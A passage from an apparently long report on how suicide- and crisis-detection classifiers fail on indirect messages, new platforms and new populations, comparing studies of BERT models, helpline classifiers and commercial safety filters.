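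Memorisation can also make test results misleading. Boulila and colleagues used a dataset that its creators had enlarged with altered copies of posts. After an ordinary random split, 50.2% of the test posts shared an origin with a training post, so a model could get them right by remembering that training post. The researchers prevented this by keeping all versions of a post on the same side of the split. They also cite a study in which a similar correction lowered the average F1 from about 0.96 to 0.67.

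### Training for the worst group

If average error is the wrong target, developers can choose another. Sagawa and colleagues tested a method called group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

min over θ of max over *g* of (average loss in group *g*).

In the toy sample, the phrase rule has error rates of 0% on explicit crisis messages, 100% on indirect ones and 1% on the rest. Adding the cue changes these rates to 0%, 0% and 5%. Group-robust training would adopt the cue because the worst error rate among the groups falls from 100% to 5%. It would do so even if the last group had 100,000 messages, because a group's size does not affect its error rate. Reviewers would then have to read 4,000 extra false alarms.

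At first, the method raised BERT's worst-group accuracy only from 65.7% to 66.4%. The network already fitted nearly every training example, so the worst group had little training error left to reduce. The method worked much better when the researchers stopped training before the network could fit everything. Worst-group accuracy was then 77.7%, compared with 66.0% for ordinary training stopped at the same point, while overall accuracy was slightly lower, at 81.4% compared with 82.8%.

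The method requires someone to assign every training example to a group in advance. A helpline could do this for a dialect it knows its classifier handles badly, but not for a metaphor nobody has seen before. One broad group for all indirect messages would only partly solve the problem, because the method averages the loss within each group. Common hints would dominate that average, just as explicit statements dominate the average over the whole sample.

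### Under-represented topics inside a suicide classifier

Developers who know about a gap can also fill it with new examples. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026) examined how this changes a classifier internally. They fine-tuned ALBERT, a small relative of BERT, on Reddit posts by people whom annotators had rated for suicide risk. They fine-tuned a second copy on 30% of the original data mixed with ChatGPT-generated posts on topics that were scarce in the original, such as racism and immigration.

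To compare the two models, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set, here 4,096. For each topic, they averaged the features active when the classifier processed posts about it, and did the same for Reddit posts unrelated to suicide. They measured the cosine distance between the two averages. A distance of 0 means the model represents both kinds of post using features in the same proportions, and a larger distance means it separates them more clearly.

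| Topic | Trained on original data | Trained with added posts |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 0.015 | 0.199 |
| Bullying | 0.019 | 0.206 |
| Racism | 0.024 | 0.239 |
| Anxiety | 0.049 | 0.268 |
| Relationship problems | 0.178 | 0.513 |
| Hopelessness | 0.217 | 0.200 |
| Unemployment | 0.903 | 0.824 |

In the first model, posts about immigration or racism were nearly indistinguishable from unrelated text by this measure, as expected for topics with few training examples. But posts about anxiety were also very close to unrelated text, even though Ghanadian and colleagues list anxiety among the topics that are common in suicide datasets. The number of examples is therefore probably not the only influence, and distinctive vocabulary may matter too.

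Some of the increase may reflect the style of the posts rather than their topics. The topic posts in the test were synthetic, the unrelated posts were real, and only the second model had trained on synthetic text, so it may have learned to recognise generated posts. That would not explain why the distances for hopelessness and unemployment fell. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) points out that sparse autoencoders can also be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. Most importantly, the researchers did not measure how many crisis messages on each topic the models missed, or alter the features to see whether the classifications changed. The first model's weak representation of immigration is a reason to test it on crisis messages about immigration, but it does not prove that the model misses them.

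### What pretraining adds

The toy classifier learns only from its labelled messages, but a modern one starts from a pretrained language model. That model may already represent "tired of being alive" as close in meaning to "want to die", even if no labelled message contains the first phrase. If so, unusual messages share features with typical ones, and the third premise is too strong.

Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues (2025) provide a rough test in *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*. They fine-tuned BERT on about 232,000 posts, half from a suicide forum and half from a forum for teenagers. Most of the suicidal posts were explicit. The classifier missed 3.3% of suicidal posts in a held-out set from the same forums and 11.5% of 1,605 synthetic posts that expressed suicidal thoughts only indirectly. It still caught most of the indirect posts,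 so it did not depend entirely on explicit phrases.

This test probably makes the classifier look better than it is. The indirect posts averaged 420 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 168 for the Reddit posts, so the classifier had more to work with than it would in a short text to a helpline. The indirect posts also included no harmless ones. The classifier had learned to separate a suicide forum from teenagers' everyday chat, so it might have flagged any long, unhappy post, and the test could not have revealed this. In the toy case, the problem with the cue was that people in no danger also used it.

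Pretraining has not eliminated shortcuts. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues reported that BERT could do better than chance on a test of reasoning just by detecting the word "not". More recent models are much more capable, but *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found that two pretrained models that process both images and text still relied on misleading cues. Fine-tuning them on many kinds of misleading example improved their accuracy on kinds they had not seen but lowered it on ordinary examples. The experiment used pictures and fairly small models, so it is only indirect evidence about crisis messages. Large chatbots are a separate case because they can judge a message without fine-tuning on labelled examples.

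### Whether better average accuracy also helps unusual messages

Another objection is that a model with a better average score usually does better on unfamiliar data too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 image models and compared their accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar test sets. When they rescaled the two accuracies and plotted one against the other, the models often fell almost exactly on a straight line. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and a newer set of test pictures, the fit had an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect line. Accuracy was usually lower on the unfamiliar pictures, but the models that did best on one set also did best on the other. If crisis classifiers behaved like this, developers could help people who write unusually just by improving the average score.

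Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. Models that detected tumours in tissue images with 95% accuracy scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, showed that even when models with higher accuracy on familiar data also do better on unfamiliar data overall, they can do worse on some of it. They searched unfamiliar test sets for subsets where this happened. One dataset consisted of online comments to be classified as toxic or not, a task much closer to crisis detection than recognising photographs. Using 710 language models, they found such a subset of about 25,000 among the 52,823 unfamiliar comments. In a set of chest X-rays, the subset made up about three quarters of the images.

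The researchers selected these examples with one group of models and confirmed the negative pattern with another, so their search did not make the pattern inevitable. General difficulty does not explain it either, because the examples that models most often got wrong showed almost no trend. On randomly chosen examples, accuracy still rose with accuracy on familiar data. The trend on the selected pictures was also positive for pretrained models that read images and text, but the researchers warn that those models may have seen the datasets in pretraining. The experiment can't establish that a helpline's unusual messages would show the negative pattern.

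The toy case shows how such a reversal can arise. With 100,000 other messages, the phrase rule is 99.0% accurate overall, compared with 95.0% for the rule that includes the cue. But the phrase rule misses all 50 indirect crisis messages, while the other rule catches them all.

Standard benchmarks may rarely include this kind of conflict. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) audited the leading ones in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* and concluded that most lack the shifts that would expose a harmful shortcut. This weakens the support for ordinary training from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which found that the ordinary method, empirical risk minimisation, did as well when carefully tuned as methods designed for unfamiliar data. Those methods have little to correct on a benchmark without such shifts.

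Wrong labels can also break the link between accuracy on familiar messages and accuracy on unfamiliar ones. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that wrong labels, combined with irrelevant features, can make accuracy on unfamiliar data fall as accuracy on familiar data rises. In crisis datasets, labels based on which forum a post came from are often wrong, because people who post in a suicide forum are not always suicidal.

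A labelled set of indirect messages would tell developers far more about how much accuracy drops than unlabelled live messages would. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested methods for predicting accuracy on unfamiliar data without labels and found that they failed when strong misleading correlations defined the subgroups. In the toy case, the 50 indirect messages are enough to show that the phrase rule catches none of them, provided that the developers report sensitivity on those messages separately.

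## What happens when a classifier meets a new platform, population or language

A labelled set of indirect messages is hard to assemble because most ways of finding people in danger rely on those people saying they are in danger. Researchers usually collect training and test data in the same way, so a high score may mean only that the classifier recognises the kind of person they knew how to find. They can check this by testing the classifier on data that someone else collected in a different way.

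### How researchers find their examples

Researchers build many datasets from self-declared diagnoses. They search public posts for statements such as "I was just diagnosed with depression", count the people who wrote them as depressed, and collect the rest of their posts. They do this because clinical assessments are expensive and, as *Then and Now* (2022) explains, privacy policies often prevent institutions from sharing them. But this method misses people who have no diagnosis or would never announce one, and some of them probably end up in the comparison group. It also applies the depression label to posts from months or years when the writer may have been well.

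Forum membership is an easier label to collect. People who post in a depression forum count as depressed, and people who post in a general forum count as healthy. This method selects people who sought others to talk to, and the most open of them write much of the text. *MATCHA* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected posts from forums for seven conditions on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Users who had openly disclosed a diagnosis, medication or treatment made up 9% to 29% of each forum's users but wrote 35% to 62% of its posts.

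People also write differently outside such forums. Negative-emotion words were more common among the openly depressed users than among comparison users, by 2.5 percentage points in the forum but only 1.1 points on their own pages. A classifier trained on the forum posts would therefore detect fewer of the signs it had learned when applied to the same people's ordinary posts.

A dataset collected by searching for suicide-related phrases or hashtags leaves out crisis messages that don't contain them. Using a language model to find examples may reduce this problem but does not eliminate it. Jin and colleagues had a model pick out posts that disclosed a condition, then checked 100 posts it had selected and 100 it had rejected. Of the rejected posts, 18 were genuine disclosures, and these often referred to the writer only implicitly or barely mentioned medication. The reported sensitivity of 83%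 depends on having checked equal numbers of selected and rejected posts. If rejected posts outnumbered selected ones nine to one, and the share of genuine disclosures in each group stayed the same, the model would have found only about 35% of the disclosures.

Counsellors' ratings are better evidence, because the counsellor has talked with the person and can ask about suicide. But the ratings cover only people who contacted a service, and counsellors do not always ask. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which over half of telephone crisis calls included no assessment of suicide risk.

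### From one dataset to another

Classifiers often do extremely well on new posts from the source that supplied their training data. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (2026), for example, reports F1 scores from 93% to over 99% and presents them as a sign that its datasets are consistent and suitable as benchmarks. A classifier could also get scores like these by learning how the researchers chose the two groups.

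Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, investigated this with classifiers that use a person's posts to judge whether they are depressed. Their released code lists two collections of Twitter users and three of Reddit users. They found a "substantial loss" in performance when classifiers trained on one platform were applied to the other. They also found differences between the depressed users and the others that could make a classifier look better than it was. For instance, if the depressed users' posts came from later years, a classifier could separate the groups by what was in the news.

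Performance can also fall without a change of platform. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (Nguyen, Yates and colleagues, 2022) used three Reddit datasets. The first compared members of a depression forum with users of a general question forum. The other two relied on self-declared diagnoses, but only one excluded everything written in mental-health forums.

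A BERT classifier trained on forum members had an AUROC of 0.98 on other people from the same dataset, but only 0.66 on the diagnosis dataset without mental-health forum posts. A BERT classifier trained on that diagnosis dataset had an AUROC of 0.86 on its own dataset, and 0.82 and 0.84 on the other two. Much of the forum-trained classifier's high score probably came from telling one forum from another.

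A classifier's threshold can fail on new data even when the classifier still ranks people fairly well. On the diagnosis dataset that kept mental-health forum posts, the forum-trained classifier had a respectable AUROC of 0.84, but its F1 was 0.15, compared with 0.82 on its original dataset. Depressed users made up 10% to 13% of both datasets, so a change in prevalence cannot explain the drop. A helpline that adopted such a classifier with its original threshold could get very poor results.

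The newest cross-dataset test found even larger losses. Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, trained four models on 35,556 posts labelled as normal, depression, anxiety or stress, then tested them on Reddit comments and tweets. One model's earlier training had included the Reddit data. The other three had AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 on posts like those in their training data, 0.64 to 0.69 on Reddit and 0.60 to 0.61 on Twitter. They classified 41% to 46% of the tweets correctly, while labelling every tweet "normal" would have been correct 44% of the time.

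The change of platform does not account for all of this loss, since the training collection already mixed posts from several social networks. The Reddit and Twitter posts were originally labeled with emotions, which Pall and Yadav converted by counting sadness as depression and anger as stress. They acknowledge that anger is an imperfect match for clinical stress. A model that did not label an angry tweet as stress may have been right by the definition it had learned, so part of the loss is concept shift. The new texts were also much shorter, averaging 14 words on Reddit and 19 on Twitter, compared with 118 in the original collection.

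Pall and Yadav tried two remedies, each using a tenth of the new labelled data. The first, temperature scaling, divides a model's raw scores by a constant so that its confidence better matches its accuracy. It cut the average mismatch by 88% but left the AUROC almost unchanged, because dividing all the scores by the same number never changes which category scores highest. The second, fine-tuning the models on the same examples (625 from Reddit or 286 from Twitter), raised the AUROC by 0.216 on average, recovering about 60% of the loss. Some of that gain must come from learning the new definitions, but a helpline has its own definitions too, and labelling a few hundred messages would take a modest amount of work.

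### What the 2026 review found about validation

Most published suicide classifiers have never been tested this way. In *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?*, García-Martínez, López-del Hoyo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 studies and rated 13 at high risk of bias, five at unclear risk and none at low risk. Common problems were small or unbalanced samples, too little separation between training and test data, and no independent validation. The review's table lists only one study as externally validated. The review excluded conference papers and models without a psychological component, so it omits much of the computer-science literature.

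The review's table also suggests how much reported performance depends on the source of the labels. Eleven of the studies reported an AUROC. Seven of them asked people about suicidal thoughts, with a questionnaire or a direct question, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.87. The other four took their labels from the posts themselves or from existing datasets, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.88 to 0.995. The studies differ in many other ways, but the labels explain part of the gap, because some people disclose suicidal thoughts in a survey and post nothing about them. A dataset labelled from posts either leaves those people out or counts them as safe.

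The externally validated study is also the best evidence in the review on a change of population. It tested SAIPH, a program that estimates states such as hopelessness from a person's tweets. SAIPH had an AUROC of 0.88 on an independent set of Twitter users whose posts annotators had labelled. The external test used survey answers from students with an average age of 19 and from a group with an average age of 49, and the AUROCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.87. The loss was moderate, but the source of the labels changed along with the population.

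Other differences between populations remain untested. Only eight of the 18 studies directly reported basic demographic details. In those that reported gender, 63% to 100% of participants were female, although men die by suicide much more often than women. If men at risk of suicide write differently from women at risk, most of these studies could not have detected it.

### Tests at crisis services

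Crisis services have better labels than forums do, and their classifiers process the type of messages this report covers. But the two helpline studies below and the Cerebral study each tested their classifier only within the service that supplied the training data.

Broadbent and colleagues studied 5,992 conversations with users in Utah, Idaho and Nevada on SafeUT, a crisis and tip line app. The clinical social workers who counselled the users had rated the risk in each conversation, and the researchers counted the 15% above the lowest rating as higher-risk. They further pretrained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 120,000 SafeUT conversations, then trained it on the ratings. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.90 and a specificity of 93%, but it missed 38% of the higher-risk conversations. A simpler model that counted words and word pairs had nearly the same AUROC, 0.88, but missed 60%, so the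 threshold for flagging a conversation accounts for some of the misses.

Four reviewers then read the 32 higher-risk conversations that the best version of the classifier had missed. They judged 15 (47%) to be lower-risk. Suicide had come up in 24, but in 20 the person's original concern was resolved by the end. Broadbent and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned sensible signs of risk and that some of the counsellors' ratings were wrong. Counsellors were handling several stressful conversations at once. They could also see a person's earlier contacts with the service, which the classifier could not.

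This reading is reasonable, but it explains only some of the misses. The test set had roughly 88 higher-risk conversations. Removing the 15 disputed ones would raise sensitivity from about 64% to about 77%, so the classifier would still have missed nearly a quarter. The reviewers also read only the conversations in which the classifier and the counsellor disagreed, so their review could turn errors into correct decisions but not the reverse. Their findings on false alarms are harder to use, because the paper's table gives 39% of those conversations as higher-risk, while its text gives only 40% as lower-risk.

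*An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* (Thomas, 2025) describes a classifier for krisenchat, a German text line for young people. Three trained raters sorted 1,348 conversations into no suicidal thoughts, suicidal thoughts, and a more advanced stage that included intent, preparation or an attempt. The classifier's average AUROC was 0.89. Its AUROC was 0.96 for recognising conversations without suicidal thoughts, and 0.85 and 0.87 for the two suicidal groups.

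The team's selection of these conversations probably removed many of the hardest ones. The suicidal group included only conversations that counsellors had marked as suicidal. The team discarded conversations that were too short to assess or had ended early. It also checked the comparison group by hand and replaced any conversation that showed suicidal thoughts or severe self-harm. If a young person hinted at suicide but the counsellor didn't mark it, the conversation could not enter the suicidal group, and a rater who spotted the hint would have removed it from the comparison group. The team also used accuracy on the test set to decide when to stop training, which tends to inflate the reported scores.

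Cerebral's system had the most realistic test of the three. Swaminathan and colleagues ran it on a later month of live messages, which shows that it still worked after half a year of change at the same company. Its sensitivity was also 98% for patients aged 18 to 21, but that group sent only about 40 crisis messages. The keyword filter may have missed more than the four crisis messages already mentioned, because a table in the paper shows 28 that contained none of the filter's terms. If the table is right, the system's overall sensitivity was about 93%, not 97.5%.

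### Slang, mixed languages and other languages

Slang and mixed languages are plausible causes of misses. In *Early Detection of Mental Health Crises through Artifical-Intelligence-Powered Social Media Analysis*, Mansoor and Ansari (2024) attribute 24% of their model's misses to platform-specific slang or jargon, 17% to posts in more than one language, and 31% to symptoms that were subtle or came on gradually.

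These percentages are too poorly documented to rely on. The paper does not report how many misses the researchers examined, who assigned the causes or whether different people agreed on them. It includes no measure of agreement between the three psychiatrists who labelled 100,000 posts. It also describes a successful test on an outside support forum but does not name the forum or give the number of posts taken from it.

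The model's F1 was similar in English, Spanish, Mandarin and Arabic, between 0.83 and 0.87. Even if this result is sound, it does not show how the model would perform in a fifth language, because the model had trained on all four. The krisenchat classifier was built on a language model that had learned from text in 100 languages, but the team trained and tested the classifier only in German, so its performance in other languages is also unknown.

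Jin and colleagues compared their Weibo dataset with an English-language Twitter dataset covering the same kinds of conditions. Differences between the two platforms were often larger than differences between the conditions. If a classifier were moved from one platform to the other, its input would therefore change more than it does between many of the conditions it had learned to distinguish. The datasets differed in language, culture, platform and selection, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of each. Twitter users were selected through self-reports that matched set patterns, while Weibo users were selected through forums.

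To measure the effect of language alone, researchers could have bilingual clinicians rewrite the same crisis messages in another language, or in a mix of two, and compare the classifier's sensitivity on each version. The clinicians would also need to rewrite harmless messages so that the researchers could count false alarms.

### Where transfer has worked

Some models have kept most of their accuracy on new data. In *Different Affordances on Facebook and SMS Text Messaging Do Not Impede Generalization*, Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2023) recruited 120 people who shared both their Facebook posts and their text messages. The participants wrote quite differently in the two places, discussing leisure and feelings on Facebook and making plans by text. The researchers applied models developed on Facebook posts to both sources and compared the estimates with the participants' survey answers. For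 six of the eight models, including all those for depression, stress and life satisfaction, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two sources.

A study of 120 people can easily miss a real loss in accuracy. For one depression model, the correlation with the survey answers was 0.36 on Facebook and 0.29 on text messages. For another, it fell from 0.25 to 0.08, and even that drop was not significant. A correlation of this size measured in 120 people is uncertain by about 0.17 in either direction. The models were also weak to begin with, so they had little accuracy to lose. Still, unlike most transfer studies, this one used the same people and survey answers in both tests, so differences in either could not have caused a loss.

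*StressRoBERTa* (2025) reports an F1 of 82% for detecting stress in tweets, using a model given extra training on Reddit forums about depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. Its F1 was 81% on Reddit posts from a wider range of communities. The result suggests that some of what a model learns from one platform's mental-health posts is useful on another.

Nguyen and colleagues deliberately limited what their classifier could learn. They started from the PHQ-9, a questionnaire clinicians use to screen for depression, which covers nine symptoms such as poor sleep, low mood and thoughts of self-harm. For each symptom, they wrote search patterns, such as "can't sleep", and trained a small classifier on the matching posts. They filtered out many posts in which the writer denied the symptom or described someone else's. A final model then used only the nine symptom scores for each of a person's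 posts, not the words, to predict whether that person was depressed. It could not learn that depressed people in the dataset talked about a particular topic unless that topic affected a symptom score.

In another version, they added a tenth score that the model could use for anything that helped on the training data. The table gives the AUROC of each version when it was tested on a different dataset. "Filtered" means that the diagnosis dataset excluded mental-health forum posts.

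| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary BERT | Nine symptom scores | Nine scores and a free one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum members | Diagnoses, filtered | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Forum members | Diagnoses, unfiltered | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Diagnoses, filtered | Forum members | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Diagnoses, filtered | Diagnoses, unfiltered | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Diagnoses, unfiltered | Forum members | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
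| Diagnoses, unfiltered | Diagnoses, filtered | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

The symptom scores helped clearly in two of the six cases, made little or no difference in three and did slightly worse in one. The largest gain came where the ordinary classifier had lost the most. The free score erased that gain, which is good evidence that the restriction had been blocking shortcuts. But the restriction also lowered performance on new people from the forum dataset, where the nine-score version had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.98 for ordinary BERT.

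Symptom scores still depend on how people describe their symptoms. When the researchers trained the self-harm classifier on posts that matched some of its search patterns and tested it on posts that matched the others, its F1 was between 0.66 and 0.68. And a person who only asks a friend to look after the dog starting Friday mentions none of the nine symptoms.

In all these successes, what the model had to detect stayed much the same while the setting changed. Liu and colleagues used the same survey answers for both sources, and the PHQ-9 defines the same nine symptoms whichever forum a post comes from. Pall and Yadav's models, by contrast, were tested on new labels as well as a new kind of text.

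Liu's and Nguyen's models also had a lot of text for each person. Half of Liu's participants supplied more than 3,600 words of text messages, and Nguyen's classifiers used up to 400 posts per user. With that much text, a model can misinterpret one unusual post and still classify the person correctly from the others. A helpline classifier may have only one sentence to work with when someone sends their first message.

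## Indirect messages, coded messages and distracting details

When a classifier moves to a new platform, the topics, message length and meaning of the labels often change together. To learn how much the wording matters, researchers can keep the task fixed and compare explicit crisis messages with indirect ones. They can also leave the crisis message unchanged and vary the text around it.

### Explicit and indirect messages compared

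Song and colleagues trained their BERT classifier on mostly explicit Reddit posts, then tested it on indirect posts from a test set that Tong Li, Shu Yang and colleagues created for *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025). Li, Yang and colleagues had language models write the posts using two ideas from psychology: automatic negative thoughts, and a test of how closely people associate themselves with death. Song and colleagues cite this work as evidence that large language models often miss subtle cues.

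The paper's own results are more mixed. The researchers gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models since replaced by newer ones, different instructions for judging the posts. One set asked for a balanced expert judgement, another asked for a conservative one, and a third told the model to treat any doubtful post as suicidal. The paper does not list false-alarm rates for the Reddit posts, but they can be calculated from its F1 scores because the test set had almost equal numbers of suicidal and harmless posts.

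| Classifier | Suicidal Reddit posts flagged | Harmless Reddit posts flagged (calculated) | Indirect posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 96.7% | 2% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5, balanced | 84.8% | 14% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5, flag if in doubt | 99.98% | 82% | 99.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, balanced | 90.5% | 6% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, conservative | 93.4% | 7% | 97.5% |
| Two-stage system, statistical models | 98.1% | 2% | 99.4% |
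| Two-stage system, language models | 98.7% | 4% | 99.9% |

GPT-5 flagged half of the indirect posts with one set of instructions and 99% with a more sensitive set. With the more sensitive instructions, it also flagged about four in five harmless Reddit posts. Because the indirect set has no harmless posts, the 99% is not evidence that GPT-5 recognized the hints.

GPT-4o-mini did better on the indirect posts than on the Reddit ones, which suggests that these indirect posts are not always harder. A model wrote each indirect post at length to convey suicidal thoughts, but a real hint may be a single sentence in a message about something else.

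The two-stage system has the best results in the table. BERT first scores every post, and the system accepts its decision if the post is short and BERT is confident. If the post is long or BERT is uncertain, it goes to a second stage, where either three language models with different instructions vote, or the system combines BERT's score with those of simpler statistical models. The simpler models use features extracted by a language model, such as the level of distress and any hint of farewell.

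All 1,605 indirect posts went to the second stage, and the length rule may have sent many of them there. A short indirect post that BERT confidently scored as harmless would not reach the second stage. The experiment therefore shows that the second stage can recognise long indirect posts, but not whether the system would send short ones to it.

*InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025) tested four chatbots on explicit and indirect crises in 17 scripted conversations with people caring for a relative. The conversations lasted from three turns to more than twenty, and another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged the replies. On average, the chatbots detected 36.9% of explicit crises and 13.8% of masked ones, Madad's term for crises the carer only hints at, for instance by saying they don't know how much longer they can go on.

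| Chatbot | Explicit crises detected | Masked crises detected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 42.5% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 18.2% | 5.3% |

The gap between the columns is more credible than the rates. The judge's scale combined recognising a crisis with responding well to it, so a chatbot that noticed the danger but replied badly could lose marks. Madad had not yet checked the judge against human experts, and each chatbot went through each scenario only once. Newer models have since replaced all four chatbots. Still, every chatbot did 13 to 31 percentage points worse on masked crises.

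### Personal risk, other people and jokes

People also use explicit words about suicide when they are joking or worried about someone else. *Triaging Casual From Critical* (Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues, 2026) examined this in private Instagram conversations donated by 151 Americans aged 13 to 21. The study's best model, a smaller version of BERT called DistilBERT, was 99% accurate at separating messages about self-harm or suicide from other messages.

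The researchers then gave the model only messages about self-harm or suicide and asked it to sort them into personal disclosures, talk about other people, and exaggeration or humour. Its accuracy dropped to 89% because this is a different task, and recognising who is at risk is much harder than recognising the subject.

DistilBERT recognised 97% of the exaggerations but only 73% of the personal disclosures, so it was more likely to miss people at risk. Of the 83 errors that Qadir and colleagues broke down by type, 39 were personal disclosures that the model classified as exaggeration, and 15 were exaggerations classified as personal disclosures. A service that used this model to screen out jokes would also screen out many genuine disclosures that a simple search for the subject would have caught.

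An imbalance in the training data may explain part of this. The paper's table lists 1,262 exaggerated conversations and 498 personal disclosures, but its text swaps the two numbers. If the table is right, training to minimise average error would have biased a model towards classifying ambiguous messages as exaggeration.

More context helped somewhat. When the model received a stretch of conversation, usually 15 to 20 messages, its accuracy rose to 91% and its sensitivity to personal disclosures rose from 73% to 79%. In one conversation, it treated an outright statement of suicidal intent as exaggeration until it also received the reply, in which a friend begged the writer not to do it.

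Qadir and colleagues also removed keywords associated with self-harm and suicide from the data. The model still found 95% of the messages on the subject, compared with 98% before, so it had evidently learned more than a list of words. But its positive predictive value fell from 99% to 80%. An explicit message with its keywords deleted also differs from a message by someone who avoids those words. The rest of its wording may still be typical of explicit messages, whereas a person who is hinting may write about something else entirely.

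### The Verily filter and its rivals

Nelson and colleagues tested a filter belonging to the health technology company Verily. It is a large language model instructed to recognise eight kinds of crisis: suicide, self-harm, psychosis, abuse, neglect, eating disorders, substance misuse and violence towards others. The researchers used language models to write 900 crisis messages and 900 others, and two clinicians labelled them. The filter had a sensitivity of 0.990 and a specificity of 0.992.

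On the same messages, OpenAI's moderation model had a sensitivity of 0.419 and NVIDIA's guardrail 0.759. Both are general-purpose filters that weren't designed to cover all eight kinds of crisis. OpenAI's model caught 92% of the messages about violence towards others but only 10% of those about neglect and 21% of those about psychosis, so its overall sensitivity depends heavily on how many messages of each kind the researchers included.

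The difference in coverage does not explain all of the misses by OpenAI's model. Suicide is within its scope, yet it missed 41 of the 126 messages that the clinicians had labelled as suicidal. NVIDIA's guardrail missed 30 of them. The researchers used only the two systems' yes-or-no flags, so the results do not show how either would perform with a lower threshold. OpenAI's model raised one false alarm in 900 harmless messages, which suggests that its threshold was high.

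Verily funded the study, and eight of the nine authors, including both clinicians who labelled the messages, work for the company and own shares in it. These ties are a reason to want an independent test, particularly as Verily also created the dataset.

Nelson and colleagues ran a second test on 794 messages from a dataset that NVIDIA published. People rather than language models wrote these messages, though the researchers describe them as simulated. They mainly concern suicide and self-harm, and the dataset includes messages that NVIDIA used to train its own guardrail.

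| Filter | Sensitivity, Verily's messages | Sensitivity, NVIDIA's messages | Specificity, Verily's messages | Specificity, NVIDIA's messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 0.990 | 0.982 | 0.992 | 0.859 |
| OpenAI | 0.419 | 0.882 | 0.999 | 0.899 |
| NVIDIA | 0.759 | 0.907 | 0.756 | 0.886 |

OpenAI's model was the same in both tests, but its sensitivity more than doubled. Verily's filter stayed sensitive but raised far more false alarms. If 2% of messages were crises, the share of its flags that were correct would fall from 72% to 12%. The harmless messages in Verily's own dataset are easy to tell from a crisis because they are about topics like appointments, insurance and laboratory results. They do not test the filter on the kinds of jokes and worried talk about friends that DistilBERT misclassified.

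### What an average sensitivity can hide

The mix of crisis messages in Verily's dataset matters as much as the choice of harmless ones. Nelson and colleagues classified 91.1% of the crisis messages as direct and 8.9%, or about 80, as ambiguous. In their example of an ambiguous message, the writer is frightened of a man but never mentions violence. Most of these 80 probably count as indirect messages in the sense used here, because clinicians agreed that they were crises.

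Verily's filter missed nine crisis messages, which gives an overall sensitivity of 0.990 whether those messages were ambiguous or direct. If it missed both kinds at the same rate, about one of the nine was ambiguous. If all nine were ambiguous, it caught every direct message but missed about one in nine ambiguous messages.

The paper does not report how many of the missed messages were ambiguous, or which ones, but its tables can be used to break the misses down by subject. One table lists all the errors for each kind of crisis, and another lists only the errors on messages that the filter had flagged. Subtracting the second from the first leaves five missed messages about eating disorders, three about suicide and one about neglect.

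About 8.6% of the crisis messages contained slang or disguised language, and the paper gives no separate sensitivity for these either. Many of them were also direct, because a slang term for suicide can be as clear as the ordinary word to anyone who knows it. A language model may have learned such terms in pretraining, but it cannot have learned a code that one person invented, such as a colour with a private meaning.

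If *q* is the share of crisis messages that are indirect, then

overall sensitivity = (1 − *q*) × sensitivity to explicit messages + *q* × sensitivity to indirect messages.

With *q* at 8.9%, even a filter that missed every indirect message could score 0.911. The table applies the formula to several classifiers, first with Verily's mix and then with 37.6% indirect messages, as in Wang and colleagues' group chats.

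| Classifier | Explicit | Indirect | Overall, 8.9% indirect | Overall, 37.6% indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary filter that misses every hint | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.911 | 0.624 |
| Verily's filter, if all nine misses were ambiguous | 1.000 | 0.888 | 0.990 | 0.958 |
| Song's BERT | 0.967 | 0.885 | 0.960 | 0.936 |
| Song's GPT-5, balanced | 0.848 | 0.517 | 0.818 | 0.723 |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because a new set of indirect messages could be easier or harder than the old one. Song's explicit column also uses Reddit posts that are mostly, but not entirely, explicit. But the table shows how two teams could test the same classifier and correctly report sensitivities of 0.911 and 0.624.

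Reporting the two groups separately would solve only part of the problem, because 80 messages are too few for a precise estimate. A sensitivity of 0.888 measured on 80 messages is uncertain by about plus or minus seven percentage points. Even if the filter had missed none of the 80, its true miss rate on such messages could still be nearly 4%. Halving the uncertainty would take about 320 messages.

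### The ChatGPT Health test

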